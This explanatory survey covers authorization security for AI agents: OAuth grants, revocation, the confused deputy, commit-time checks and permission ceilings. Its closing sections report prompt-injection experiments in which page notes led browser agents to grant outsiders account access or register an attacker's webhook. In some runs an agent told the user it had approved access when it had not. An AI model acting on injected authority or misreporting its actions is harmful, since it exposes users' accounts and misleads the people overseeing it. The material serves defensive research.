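# Security of AI agents that act on credentials, tokens and machine-readable permissions

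## What structured authority signals are and how agents meet them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. Agents send email, edit files, query databases and make payments, and almost all of these actions need somebody's permission. The permission usually comes in machine-readable form, such as an access token for a mail account, a browser already signed in to a bank, an entry in an approval log, or a file of rules about which commands may run. A structured authority signal is any item of this kind that states or proves that the agent may take an action.

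An agent's security depends a good deal on what happens to these signals between a person granting permission and the agent acting on it. Code verifies some of them and blocks the request if the check fails. Others are only text that the model reads, so anyone who can add text to what the agent reads can forge them. Even a signal that passes its check may be out of date, held by the wrong party, or issued for a different purpose.

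### The agent loop

An agent works in a cycle. The software around the model gathers the developer's instructions, the user's request, notes from earlier sessions and the results of earlier steps into a text called the context. The model reads the context and writes a continuation. If the continuation has the form of a tool call, the software sends a request to a service, which carries it out or refuses it. The software then adds the service's response to the context, and the cycle repeats until the model writes a final reply.

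A tool call is a short message that names a tool and gives its arguments. In an example from Composio's vendor guide, *The MCP 2026-07-28 Update*, the tool is `search` and its one argument is the word "otters". A message of much the same length could call `transfer_funds` with an account number and a sum, and produce an effect, meaning a lasting change such as a payment, a deletion or a new access right. South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, explains that such tools are often wrappers around interfaces (APIs) that services already offer to other programs, with a description added for the model to read. He considers the Model Context Protocol (MCP) the most widely adopted standard for connecting models to tools. Its first design had no authentication.

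The model usually writes the tool call, and the agent's software attaches the credential, which is data that a service accepts as proof of identity or permission. The model may never see the credential. This separation is weaker on a user's own machine. The June 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol (2025) made authorization optional and specified that locally run tools should take their credentials from the environment, the settings that an operating system passes to a running program. An agent that can run commands on the same machine can often read those settings too.

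South argues that, to a service, an agent is one more client application, and that decades of practice with client applications still apply. The difference is in how the user gives the initial instruction. A click on a button clearly records what the user wanted, but an agent may get a scanned invoice and a voice message and have to work out from them how much authority the user meant to hand over.

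### One grant, from consent screen to API call

People once let a program use their account on another service by giving it their password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems with this. The program has to store the password, it gets far more access than it needs, and the owner cannot cut it off without changing the password, which also cuts off every other program that uses it. In Hardt's example, a printing service needs a customer's photographs. Under the OAuth standard, it gets its own token, which limits what it can access and for how long.

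*The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), a draft successor to OAuth 2.0, gives the example of a financial management service that reads a customer's transactions at her bank. If an agent takes the service's place and its user wants it to find duplicate charges, the exchange runs as follows.

1. The agent's software opens the bank's authorization page in the user's browser. The request carries the software's identifier, the access it wants (to read transactions, say) and a hash, or one-way fingerprint, of a random secret that the software keeps to itself.
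2. The user signs in on the bank's page and sees a consent screen. She approves. Her recorded decision is the grant. Her password never reaches the agent.
3. The bank's authorization server, the machine that issues tokens, sends the browser back to the agent's software with a temporary code.
4. The software sends the authorization server this code and the random secret. The server hashes the secret and compares the result with the fingerprint from the first step. A match shows that the program collecting the token is the program that asked for it.
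5. The server returns an access token. In the draft's example the token is a meaningless-looking string of 22 characters, with the type "Bearer" and a lifetime of 3,600 seconds.
6. When the model later proposes a tool call that reads transactions, the software puts the token in the header of the request. The bank's service checks that the token has not expired and that it covers the data in question, then sends the data.

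A credential's scope is the set of operations and resources it covers. In OAuth, a scope is a list of short strings. The standard defines none of these strings, so each service or extension defines its own. The user can therefore narrow the agent's access only by using strings that have already been defined. For example, a bank may well offer "read transactions", but it is unlikely to offer "read transactions only to find duplicates".

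The token in the example is a bearer token, a credential that works for whoever holds it. Hardt and colleagues recommend a stronger kind that also requires the sender to prove knowledge of a secret, so a thief with only a copy of the token cannot use it.

A credential stops working automatically when it expires. Even if an access token expires after an hour, the server may also issue a refresh token, a second credential that the software exchanges for new access tokens. Hardt and colleagues mention servers that extend the refresh token's life for as long as the software uses it at least once every seven days. Access can easily continue after the user has forgotten the consent screen. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, observes that OAuth deployments often assume fairly short interactions, while an agent's task may continue long after the user's last message and require further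 privileges.

Revocation is the withdrawal of a grant or credential before it expires. How quickly it takes effect depends on how the issuer built the token. Some tokens are only reference numbers, which the service checks with the authorization server each time it receives one, so a withdrawal can take effect at the next request. Other tokens contain the permissions themselves under a digital signature, a value that the issuer computes from the message with a secret key and that the service can check without contacting the issuer. API Evangelist (2026), a commentator's blog, points out that the signature proves who issued the statement and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the issuer still wants it honoured. A service that checks only the signature and the expiry time will go on accepting the token after the issuer has disabled the account. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt,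 Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) acknowledges that immediate withdrawal of a self-contained token requires extra communication between the servers, and that news of a withdrawal may reach some servers later than others.

Hardt and colleagues explain that in older systems, each service evaluated its policies at every call. For efficiency, OAuth's designers moved this evaluation to an authorization server, which does it when it creates a token. The service then only needs to validate the token. The main decision about an agent's access therefore comes before anyone knows which calls the model will propose.

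A signed-in session gives an agent authority more directly. After a user logs in to a website, the site gives her browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with every request, and treats requests carrying it as hers. An agent that operates her browser can do anything the session allows, usually with no scope to limit it and no consent screen. South says such agents bypass the controls that services have built around their APIs.

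Many agents also have no grant of their own. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a survey finding that 45.6% of organizations run agents on shared API keys, which are credentials that several programs use. The figure is second-hand, so it is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the exchange described above is far from universal.

### Who reads the signal

The effect of a false signal depends on what reads it. Services verify tokens, signatures and sessions in code, so a request with a bad token fails even if the model treats the request as authorized. Under the July 2026 revision of MCP (Model Context Protocol, 2026), protected tool servers work this way too, receiving access tokens and answering requests in the same role as the bank's service in the example.

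The agent's own software applies a second group of signals. A permission file might let a coding agent list the contents of a folder, require a person's approval before it installs a package, and forbid it to delete anything outside the project. An allow list names the sites the agent may visit. The software compares each tool call with these rules before running it. This is external enforcement, a permission check that code makes outside the model and whose result the model cannot change. A service's check on a token is also external enforcement. The local check qualifies only if the agent cannot edit the permission file or achieve a forbidden effect through a command that the rules do not mention.

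Only the model reads the remaining signals. For example, a note in the agent's memory may record that the finance director approved an invoice, the sender of a message may begin by saying she is the system administrator, or a web page may end with a line about pre-authorized transfers. Each is an authority claim, which is text in the context that asserts something is permitted but that no code has verified.

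Authority claims are hard for a model to handle because the software joins the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the user's messages, stored memory and tool output into one long sequence, which the model processes as a whole. Developers mark where each part begins, and training can teach a model to give some parts more weight than others, but this weighting is a learned tendency that no code enforces. A statement about permission inside a tool result reaches the model as text, like everything else in the sequence. Prompt injection exploits this by placing text in material the agent reads, such as an email or a web page, to make the agent do what the attacker wants. Otsuka and colleagues count even the system prompt, where developers usually state an agent's role and limits, among the things that prompt injection can manipulate.

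Neat formatting does not change which group a signal belongs to. Suppose a company keeps approvals in a database, and its payment service looks up the entry before releasing money. Code has verified that approval. If the same entry is copied into the agent's memory, it becomes an authority claim, even with every field in place and `"approved": true` at the end. Something similar happens to a genuine signed token pasted into the context, because the model cannot confirm the signature by reading it. Hardt and colleagues also tell client software not to expect to parse a token's contents.

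### Forged, stolen, stale and misapplied authority

A token is forged if nobody entitled to issue it did so, as with a photocopied disabled-parking badge. Hardt and colleagues describe attackers inventing a token or altering a real one, for instance to extend its validity. Signatures protect well against this if the issuer keeps its key safe, but anyone can forge an unsigned claim of authority by typing it.

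A stolen bearer token works for the thief because the service checks the token and cannot tell one holder from another. In the same way, a stranger who finds a hotel guest's key card can open the room with it, even though the card is genuine and the lock works as designed.

Stale authority is authority that was valid when the agent observed it but is no longer valid when the agent acts. For example, a school might hand a child to a former babysitter because the office is working from last term's list. Bucci and Lu, in *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, warn that a system that checks authority only at the start of a session may allow actions after permission has lapsed. They propose checking authority when the action takes place instead. This still leaves a small gap, because an owner can withdraw permission just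 as the action runs.

Genuine authority can also be used for the wrong action. Code can catch some cases. If an attacker takes a token meant for one service to another, the second service can refuse it, as long as the token names its intended recipient. But an agent with permission to delete files can delete the wrong folder and still pass every check, because its permission covers that folder too. Bucci and Lu trace the problem to the difference between the authority a person had in mind and the part of it that a token can express. When a third party steers the agent into the mistake, security researchers call the agent a confused deputy.

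### The claim that structure makes agents act without question

Bucci and Lu come close to claiming that structured authority signals make agents act quickly and without question. They write that a human delegate can interpret an ambiguity, ask for clarification or decline to act, whereas automated systems "act to the extent those rules permit". They offer this as a premise and report no measurements.

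The premise suits a conventional program, and it suits the service receiving the request, which is supposed to accept a valid token without checking why it was presented. It fits a language model much less clearly. South distinguishes agents from older software on the basis that agents interpret what they receive. Otsuka and colleagues point out that one model can give different outputs for identical input, so a credential that verifies what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do. A model that normally proceeds on an approval note might ask about one that looks strange. And where the software attaches the token out of the model's sight, the token can hardly have prompted the model to act, although it allowed the action to succeed.

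An agent that pays an invoice after reading `"approved": true` might also have paid it after reading an ordinary sentence, or with no approval at all. To show that the structure caused the payment, an experimenter has to give the agent the same task with and without the signal, or with the same permission as a record and as prose, and compare how often it acts. An experiment without this comparison can still show that agents act on bad authority, which matters for security, but it doesn't establish why they do. Speed has to be measured separately, for instance by counting the checks the agent makes before it acts.

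Other evidence bears on narrower parts of the claim. Access control theory can show that a harmful request will pass a valid check, whether the agent was hasty or careful. Incidents with stolen credentials show what services accept and how much damage follows, but investigators can seldom tell what the agent would have done without the credential, and failed attempts get less publicity than successful ones. Studies of people who approve agents' actions provide a baseline. If people also approve requests without questioning them, this behavior is not unique to machines. Specifications define which limits a credential can carry and which service must check them, but they contain no data on how a model behaves when it encounters a credential.

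## The theory of how valid authority produces unauthorized actions

A permission check compares a request with a recorded rule, and it can pass even though nobody entitled to allow the action has allowed it. The best-known example dates from about 1977. Hardy tells it in *The Confused Deputy* (1988) as a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

### The compiler and the billing file

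Tymshare kept its compiler in a directory called SYSX. Customers who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. Tymshare also wanted the compiler to record statistics in a file in SYSX, so it gave the compiler a "home files license", which allowed it to write to any file in that directory. The company's billing records were also in SYSX, in a file called (SYSX)BILL. A customer learned this name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. Because the compiler had the license, the operating system let it open the file, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

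The customer had no right to write to that file, but the operating system checked the compiler's rights. Hardy considers the obvious repairs and rejects them. The compiler could refuse to write to other directories, but customers had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse any name in SYSX, but the directory didn't exist under that name when the programmers wrote the code, and some users might have legitimate access to it. It could refuse (SYSX)BILL, but somebody would have to change the compiler whenever SYSX gained another sensitive file. In Hardy's view, the code was correct until Tymshare added the license.

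He traces the fault to the compiler having authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and its own license. It was meant to use the license for the statistics and the customer's authority for the debugging output, but it could not specify to the operating system which one it was using. Tymshare added a command that let a program "switch hats" between the two. With the customer's hat on, the compiler could not open the billing file. But some programs soon needed more than two hats, and things other than files also needed permissions.

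*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) reduces the confused deputy to four conditions: a user lacks a right, the deputy has it, the user sends the deputy a request, and the deputy exercises the right as a result. This helps locate the error, since Tymshare's operating system checked only whether the deputy had the right. Taken literally, though, the definition also covers legitimate writes. Customers had no right to write to the statistics file either, yet the compiler wrote to it every time one of them ran the program, as Tymshare intended. Tymshare chose the statistics file, whereas the customer chose the billing file, so a check must take into account who chose the file if it is to catch the attack and still allow the statistics to be written.

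### Ambient authority and capabilities

Ambient authority is permission that takes effect without the program specifying it. Hardy's compiler passed on only a file name, and the operating system allowed the access because one of the compiler's permissions covered it.

AI agents often rely on ambient authority. If the model's tool call names the wrong account, the agent's software still attaches its token for that service, and the call succeeds if the token covers both accounts. A signed-in browser session also provides ambient authority. *On Access Control, Capabilities, Their Equivalence, and Confused Deputy Attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk, 2016) counts cross-site request forgery among the common confused deputy attacks. A hostile web page makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site, which accepts it because the browser attaches the visitor's session cookie. An agent that operates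 a browser can become a confused deputy because the browser attaches the session cookie to the agent's requests too.

Hardy's solution is the capability, a reference that both identifies an object and gives its holder the right to use it. The compiler would have a capability for the statistics file, and a customer who wanted debugging output would pass the compiler a capability for the file that should receive it. The customer couldn't pass one for the billing file because he wouldn't have one, so the compiler would need no rule about directory names.

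Hardy reports that the capability-based systems he worked on were usually smaller than equivalent ones based on access lists, because capabilities replaced many special-purpose mechanisms. He had a commercial interest in this claim, since he was a senior architect at Key Logic, which made such a system, but his explanation of the billing file doesn't depend on it.

An OAuth access token is usually not a capability in this sense. A token with the scope "read transactions" grants the right to read, but the model specifies the account separately, in the arguments of the tool call. A token that worked for only one file and identified that file would be much closer to a capability.

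### Deputies that interpret language

Capabilities work well when the person making a request can hand over the exact object. If a user asks an agent to summarize a report, the software can give the agent a reference to that report and to nothing else. If the report contains a hidden instruction to overwrite the billing records, the agent can't carry it out, even if the model tries.

Many requests to agents are vaguer than this. "Pay the plumber's invoice" comes with neither an invoice nor a bank account, so the agent has to search the user's mail, pick one of several possible invoices and copy an account number from it. The user must therefore give the agent access to many objects in advance, and the agent chooses which to use based on how it reads the mail. The name of an object is again separate from the right to use it, but the name is now a description in ordinary language. *Beyond Proof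 of Possession* (2026) makes a related point about conventional software, where checking a file path is not enough if the path may lead to a different file.

Rajani and colleagues proved a general version of this limit. They designed a small programming language in which every memory location has an owner, and gave it two sets of rules. Under the access control rules, the system checks permission each time code writes to a location. The capability rules stop code from obtaining a reference that it isn't allowed to use. Both sets guarantee that code never writes to a location beyond its authority, but this doesn't rule out every confused deputy, because the deputy has the authority. The capability rules do stop an attacker from handing the deputy a reference to a protected object, as the Tymshare customer in effect did. They fail when the deputy already has the reference and the attacker influences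 how the deputy uses it.

*Full Provenance on the COSS Causal Axis* (2026) describes a simple case called a value attack, in which the attacker controls a value that the deputy later writes to a protected location. Even under Hardy's design, a Tymshare customer could have tried this by submitting thousands of odd programs to distort the statistics, and the compiler would still have used the proper capability for the proper file every time. An agent faces the same kind of attack when an invoice that the user did ask it to pay contains a false account number.

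Rajani and colleagues found restrictions on programs under which capabilities prevent all confused deputy attacks, but they concede that these restrictions make the language useless for almost any practical purpose. They therefore turned to provenance tracking, in which the system labels each piece of data with the parties who influenced it. The fullest version also tracks influence through decisions. Suppose a program contains the instruction "if the invoice is urgent, pay from the reserve account". Whoever wrote "urgent" on the invoice has influenced the payment, even if the payment request contains nothing from the invoice. The system adds that person's label to everything the program does inside the "if", and it refuses a write when the labels include someone without the authority to make it. Rajani and colleagues prove that this tracking prevents confused deputy attacks without the restrictions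 on programs.

A language model is hard to fit into this scheme because any text in its context may affect any later tool call. A strict version of the rule would treat every action after the first outside email as partly the work of the email's sender. This would protect the agent well, but the agent couldn't accept a meeting that a client had proposed. Applying a more permissive rule would require knowing which text influenced which call. In *SoK*, a survey of agent security research, Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) list this as an open problem and ask how anyone could prove that one piece of a model's output relies on a given piece of its input.

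*Beyond Proof of Possession* proves that a confused deputy is impossible if every effect passes through the check and the system correctly ties each effect to the request that caused it. Controlling who may start a task is not enough to meet the second condition. An agent might read a stranger's email, add "renew the supplier contract" to its to-do list, and start on the list the next morning. If the software records the renewal as a new task from the user, the record omits the stranger's part in it.

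### Five conditions at the moment of the effect

Provenance tracking does not address stale authority. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes a test called commit-time authorization, which the service applies when an effect becomes permanent. To pass, a single approval must meet five conditions.

| Condition | What must be true at that moment | Example of a failure |
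|---|---|---|
| Live grant | An entitled person or service has approved the action and has not withdrawn the approval | A manager withdraws approval while the agent is preparing a release |
| Current facts | The facts behind the approval still hold | Somebody edits a script after the manager approved it |
| Completed dependencies | Every step that had to come first has finished | A second reviewer has not yet replied |
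| Exact effect | The request matches the approved target, operation and content | The approval covers ticket 42 and the request changes ticket 99 |
| Eligible path | The part of the agent's work that sends the request may still act | The user cancelled a sub-agent, whose request then arrives late |

Every policy must require a grant that is still in force and exactly matches the action's effect. The other three conditions apply only to the kinds of action for which they are relevant.

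An action can pass one of these checks and fail another. Suppose a website's owner approves a release, then changes her mind before the agent publishes it. The files and destination haven't changed, so a check for changes to the files passes and the release goes out. In the ticket 99 example, the approval is still in force and nothing has changed since the owner gave it, but it never covered that ticket. Santos-Grueiro found published security advisories for agent products in which an approval didn't cover the effect or remained in force after the facts behind it changed.

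The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* describes a case of the first kind in an unnamed deployed system. The system signed the permission and the request as separate documents. An attacker kept the valid permission and attached a different request to it. The developers fixed this with one signature that covered both.

The check and the write must also form an indivisible step. Otherwise, the owner may withdraw approval after the check but before the write. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error. Checking more often makes it less common but does not eliminate it.

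### Two approvals for one ticket

Santos-Grueiro uses the example of a support ticket, whose version number rises whenever somebody changes it, to show why it matters that a single approval meets all the conditions.

Suppose an agent wants to change the status of ticket 42 to closed. A reviewer gave approval 3 when the ticket was at version 7. The ticket then moved to version 8, which added a message from the customer saying that the fault had come back. A reviewer gave approval 4 for version 8 but later revoked it. Nobody revoked approval 3. A reviewer who was happy to close the ticket at version 7 might well refuse now.

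| | Is the approval live? | Does it apply to version 8? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 | Yes | No, only to version 7 |
| Approval 4 | No | Yes |
| Each item checked separately | Yes, because of approval 3 | Yes, because of approval 4 |

A service that checks each item separately looks for a live approval for this change and for an approval record that names the current version. It finds both, so it closes the ticket. Both records are genuine and both checks are correct, but no live approval covers the change at version 8.

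The error is in the order of the quantifiers. The correct rule is ∃*J* ∀condition, where *J* is an approval, which requires one approval to meet every condition. The faulty service applies ∀condition ∃*J*, which lets a different approval meet each condition. The faulty rule accepts everything the correct one accepts, but also accepts mixtures of approvals like this one.

Santos-Grueiro's remedy is to make every record carry its approval's identifier and to reject any set with mixed identifiers. A simpler option is to write the version number into the approval itself. His remedy still relies on careful record-keeping, because a mixture passes if the approval service uses the same identifier twice or attaches version 8 to approval 3. An outdated approval does not block a valid one, so if the reviewer had not revoked approval 4, it would be sufficient by itself, even with approval 3 still present.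 Mixed approvals appear in his paper only in cases he constructed, so there is no evidence yet of how often real services make this mistake.

### Speed and the revocation window

All these checks end in yes or no. A bank clerk with a signed withdrawal form may still wonder why an elderly customer is emptying her account, but a service that receives a valid token compares a few values and carries out the request without further checks. Structured authority signals therefore make fast action possible, but they don't necessarily make the model reason less. A model may reason for a minute about a payment that the service then accepts almost at once.

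An agent's speed increases the number of actions it can complete after somebody withdraws its permission. In an example with invented figures, services check a 60-minute token offline, by its signature and expiry time alone, and the owner revokes it after 5 minutes. The services go on accepting the token for another 55 minutes. In that time, an agent that acts once every 2 seconds can complete 1,650 actions, while a person who acts once every 2 minutes can complete 27.

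These are upper limits, since the agent may finish its task or receive notice of the revocation and stop. A shorter token lifetime lowers them. If the token lasts 5 minutes and the owner revokes it immediately, the agent can complete at most 150 actions, provided the authorization server refuses to issue a new one. Checking every request with that server removes most of the delay, but then no request can go ahead while the server is down.

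Single-use permissions limit the damage more tightly. Santos-Grueiro considers systems in which one service keeps the approvals and another makes the change. The approval service issues a reservation for one exact effect, which works once and expires after a set time. The reservation can remain valid after the original approval is withdrawn, but it permits only one outdated action. The longest possible delay between issue and change is the reservation's lifetime plus twice the error of the services' clocks. For a 10-second reservation and clocks accurate to 1 second, that is 12 seconds. To make withdrawal take effect immediately, the services would have to be able to recall reservations or coordinate the final write.

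### Authority that outlives its purpose

If nobody revokes a valid credential, it can keep authorizing actions after its purpose has ended. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's threat model calls such actions "ghost execution." For example, an agent with permission to rebook flights for a conference might keep changing them after the user has decided to stay home. The token is still valid and the airline's check passes, because no part of the system has a record that the user's plans have changed.

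The threat model, an undated draft, divides failures of delegated authority into five groups. Authority may be too broad, leave no reliable record, go unchecked at the moment of action, rest on a compromised or misunderstood identity, or rest on an instruction that the agent misinterprets. Santos-Grueiro's conditions deal mainly with authority that goes unchecked at the moment of action. They also help with overly broad authority, since an approval for one exact effect can hardly be too broad. They don't help with misinterpretation, because all five conditions can hold even when a user approves a payment because the agent misinformed her about it.

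The draft's most unusual proposal is that systems should track whether the person who gave permission can still direct or stop the agent. It distinguishes five states: normal, temporarily unavailable, impaired, unresponsive and permanently incapacitated. A user in a coma cannot revoke a token, so the draft suggests that authority should then pass to someone she named in advance, much as it does under a power of attorney. It leaves open who would decide which state she is in, and a system that infers impairment from unusual behavior could lock a healthy person out of her accounts.

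The draft's advice on expiry is more conventional. A time limit shortens the period in which anyone can use an outdated grant, but the grant should end as soon as the reason for it does. When a system can't confirm that permission is current, the draft recommends refusing the action, except in emergencies and other cases where refusal would do more harm.

The draft also claims that a person who loses authority partway through a task stops, while an agent that can't refer the matter to somebody carries on. It offers no measurements for either claim. A person stops only if she finds out, and an employee who hasn't heard that a project is over will also keep spending its budget. The contrast is better founded as a claim about quantity, as in the calculation above, because an uninformed agent can do far more than an uninformed person before anyone notices.

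### Whether fixed permissions can govern variable behavior

In their survey, Shi and colleagues go further than the Foundation and claim that fixed permissions are inherently unable to govern agents. They call this the trust-authorization mismatch. An agent's permissions stay the same throughout a session, but its trustworthiness changes with what it reads. An agent that was safe to trust with a bank account may no longer be safe after it opens a web page containing a prompt injection.

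They support the claim with a proof. An agent with memory and tools can in principle carry out any computation, so it could run an arbitrary program and delete the root directory if, and only if, that program eventually stops. Anyone who could always predict whether such an agent will attempt the deletion could also predict whether any program will stop. This is the halting problem, which no procedure can solve in every case. Therefore, no procedure can examine an arbitrary agent in advance and decide whether it will always stay within its permissions.

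The proof is sound, but the conclusion about access control doesn't follow from it. A permission check doesn't need to predict the agent's behavior, because it can deny a request to delete the root directory when the agent makes it. The halting problem applies equally to ordinary programs, and operating systems have for decades stopped them from writing to files without permission.

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, prove the opposing result, that a fixed limit does bound what an agent can do. They call the limit a ceiling, and only the user can raise it. Their argument is a chain in which each set fits inside the next:

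actual effects ⊆ requested effects ⊆ currently active permissions ⊆ ceiling

Suppose a shop's refund agent may pay at most €50 per refund and make at most 20 refunds a day. The shop can lose at most €1,000 a day through the agent, whatever input the model receives and however badly it reasons.

The bound holds only if every refund goes through the check, the agent cannot alter the check, any sub-agent stays under the same ceiling, and the request describes everything the action will do. If a tool is described as only formatting a report but also uploads it to a website, the last condition fails and the effects can go beyond the ceiling.

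Shi and colleagues make a stronger point about actions the ceiling permits. The same permission to read email lets an agent summarize meeting notes or collect password reset links. Zhang and Zhang acknowledge that their theorem doesn't show that an action serves the user's intent, or that a combination of permitted actions can't leak information. The ceiling offers little protection when an agent may both read customer records and send email, because a single permitted email could contain the whole customer list.

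One of the survey's examples is less persuasive. Shi and colleagues cite reports from December 2025 that the Doubao AI Phone, a handset with a built-in agent, caused WeChat and Alipay to freeze many users' accounts. In their reconstruction, a user asked the agent to grab tickets in a sale and it tapped the screen every 50 milliseconds, which the apps flagged as bot activity. The phone checked only whether the agent was allowed to simulate taps. Shi and colleagues propose dividing a trust score by a risk score and blocking the action if the result is too low. For this case they calculate 1.0 × 0.9 × 0.2 ÷ 0.9 = 0.2, well below their threshold of 1.2. They chose these values by hand, and the decisive factor of 0.2 reflects taps less than 100 milliseconds apart. A fixed limit of ten taps a second would also have stopped the agent. The fault was a permission without a rate limit, so the case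 supports more detailed fixed permissions.

Fixed permissions can therefore limit what an agent can do, but not how well it chooses among permitted actions. Zhang and Zhang also consider a fixed grant insufficient, because a broad one gives the agent more authority than most of its work requires, while a narrow one either blocks useful tasks or produces constant requests for confirmation. Their design lets the active permissions shrink freely but grow only on specified evidence, and always keeps them below the ceiling. It also suspends the grant when the agent or its situation changes in a way the user did not accept in advance, which can happen even if the model stays the same. For example, a coding agent that moves from testing a program to publishing it has the same model and tools as before, but its mistakes now affect other people.

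This design could use the trust scores that Shi and colleagues propose to narrow an agent's permissions after it reads something suspicious, but using them to widen permissions would be risky. The scores depend partly on how confident the model appears, and they warn that an attacker might learn to fake this. If an attacker can push the score to its maximum, the ceiling is the only protection left.

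## Experiments in which real authority is applied to the wrong action

A browser agent that works in its user's signed-in session can approve requests in her name. In *The Agent Clicks Approve*, Hossen (2026) measured how often text on a web page leads such an agent to give an outsider lasting access to the user's account. The tests involve no forged tokens or stolen cookies. As with Hardy's compiler, one party supplies the authority and another chooses how to use it.

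### A summary that ends in an access grant

Hossen built two scenarios. In the consent scenario, a user asks the agent to read a page about a billing export and summarize the next steps. In attack runs, the page contains a two-sentence note saying that the work is stuck until an access review is cleared and telling the reader to choose the positive option. The note links to a consent page on another site, where a program called Billing Export Helper requests access to an account called Billing Workspace. The only button on that page is "Approve access". The user asked only for a summary, so she has not authorized any grant of access.

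The other scenario involves a webhook, an address to which a service sends an account's events as they happen. The user asks the agent to complete any pending setup tasks in an integration guide. The attacker's note in the guide lists one such task, registering a webhook on an outside server. If the agent enters the webhook's address in the account's settings, that server will receive the account's billing events from then on. This user did delegate some setup work, but she did not choose where her billing data would go.

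Hossen ran both scenarios in June 2026 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5. The agents used browser-use, open-source software that passes a page's text to the model and carries out the model's clicks. Their prompt didn't mention security. Both notes presented the harmful action as part of the work, and neither included an instruction to ignore the task.

The server that hosted the pages recorded every approval and registration it carried out, and Hossen compared these records with what the task had authorized. The agents' own reports would have been less reliable, because in two runs the agent told the user it had approved the access when the server had refused the approval.

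Without a defense, the agent completed the unauthorized action in all 73 attack runs, 53 in the consent scenario and 20 in the webhook scenario. When Hossen replaced the attacker's note with a harmless one, the agent sent no request in any of 92 runs. This comparison best isolates the note's effect in the 20 webhook runs, where the link to the settings page stayed in place. In the other 72, replacing the note also removed the link to the access review, so the agent had no obvious route to the approval button.

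A rate of 100% on a few fixed pages doesn't mean that every such attack works. Both notes were direct and in plain view. On a different version of the consent pages, a vaguer note in small print led Claude Haiku 4.5 to approve access in 4 of 10 runs and GPT-5.4, an older model, in none. GPT-5.4 approved access in 4 of 10 runs when the note was direct. The attack also needed only one button press or one form. Hossen points out that in WASP, an earlier benchmark for web agents, agents began to follow injected instructions far more often than they achieved the attacker's whole goal.

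The consent page did little to stop the agents from approving. In all 53 consent approvals, it displayed a permission identifier containing the word "privileged". One version also asked the reader to review the program, account and access code before approving, and Claude Haiku 4.5 still approved in all 10 runs on that version. These results are consistent with the claim that agents act on structured authority signals without question, but they don't establish it. The agent had the user's session in every run, so there were no runs without it for comparison, and ordinary prose rather than a structured signal sent the agent to the consent page.

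### A written policy in the prompt

Hossen then added a policy to the prompt that required the agent to accept only the user's task as authorization for an approval, treat page text as untrusted, and refuse unrelated requests for access. Claude Haiku 4.5 still completed the grant in 7 of 10 attack runs (95% confidence interval 35% to 93%). With the policy in place, one of 10 legitimate approvals no longer went through. Hossen did not test the policy on GPT-5.5.

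The same policy performed far better on the other version of the pages, where only 1 of 10 attacks succeeded. Those pages used the term "OAuth consent", gave the parties' roles in their web addresses, and marked the attacker's note as untrusted in the underlying code. It isn't clear which of these cues helped the model. An attacker has no reason to label a note as untrusted, so a developer who tested the policy only on the labelled pages would have badly overestimated how well it works.

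*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of how users set limits for agents, has a category for permission systems that have no known enforcement mechanism and depend only on the agent's best effort to comply.

### When the task and the page name different accounts

An agent can approve the wrong request even without an attacker. In Hossen's near-miss control test, the user tells the agent to approve Billing Export Helper's access to an account called Billing Workspace Archive, but the page requests access for the same program to a different account, Billing Workspace.

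Claude Haiku 4.5 tried to approve access to Billing Workspace anyway in all 5 of its runs. A check at the service, described below, rejected every request. GPT-5.5 submitted nothing in 8 runs and told the user that the two account names didn't match.

This result is surprising because GPT-5.5 approved access in 8 of 8 attack runs when the user had asked only for a summary. The account name in the task may have given the model something to compare the page with. A request for a summary contains no account name, so only the attacker's note mentioned access. Hossen didn't test this explanation, and both results come from a handful of runs on one set of pages. If the explanation is right, users can partly protect themselves by naming the exact account, although this did not help with Claude Haiku 4.5.

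### The authority envelope

Hossen's own defense adds a check at the service and doesn't change the prompt. The service compares each request with an authority envelope, which is a list of the exact approvals that the user's task permits, and rejects anything that isn't on it. The list is fixed before the agent starts, so no page the agent opens can add to it. Each entry for an access grant specifies the program and the account, and each entry for a webhook specifies the address.

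| User's task | Envelope | Request from the agent | Service's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarize the billing page | Empty | Billing Export Helper, Billing Workspace | Reject |
| Approve Billing Export Helper for Billing Workspace | That program and account | Billing Export Helper, Billing Workspace | Complete |
| Approve Billing Export Helper for Billing Workspace Archive | That program and account | Billing Export Helper, Billing Workspace | Reject |
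| Complete the pending setup tasks in the guide | Empty | Attacker's webhook address | Reject |
| Register a webhook at a stated address | That address | The same address | Complete |

With this check in place, the models were as easy to mislead as before. The agent sent the unauthorized request in all 70 attack runs, but the service rejected it every time. Agents often tried again, so the service rejected 103 requests in total. In all 73 control runs, where the task itself named the approval or the webhook address, the action completed.

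*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) separated the model's mistake from its effect more strictly. The experiment let a model choose one action after reading an injected instruction, then replayed that exact request with a broad token and with narrower credentials that covered only the actions and resources the task needed. Five small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, chose 2,054 actions outside their tasks across 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, mail and payments. With the broad token, 1,649 of these actions went through and the rest failed for other reasons, while none went through with the narrower credentials.

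Hagverdiyev notes that a correctly enforced limit should produce this zero. Hossen's 70 rejections are also what correct enforcement should produce, and they mainly confirm that the comparison works when the list is right. The more informative result in both studies is how often the models requested something they should not have had.

A list of permitted actions can also be too coarse. Hossen's envelope names the program and the account, but it does not check the requested scope against the task. In OAuth, the program asking for access chooses the scope it requests, so a user who approves a reporting tool for her billing account might also approve its request to change her bank details. Hossen concludes that a deployed envelope must name the scope as well. In one of Hagverdiyev's pilot runs, an agent paid a legitimate bill twice, which the credential allowed because it didn't limit the number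 of payments.

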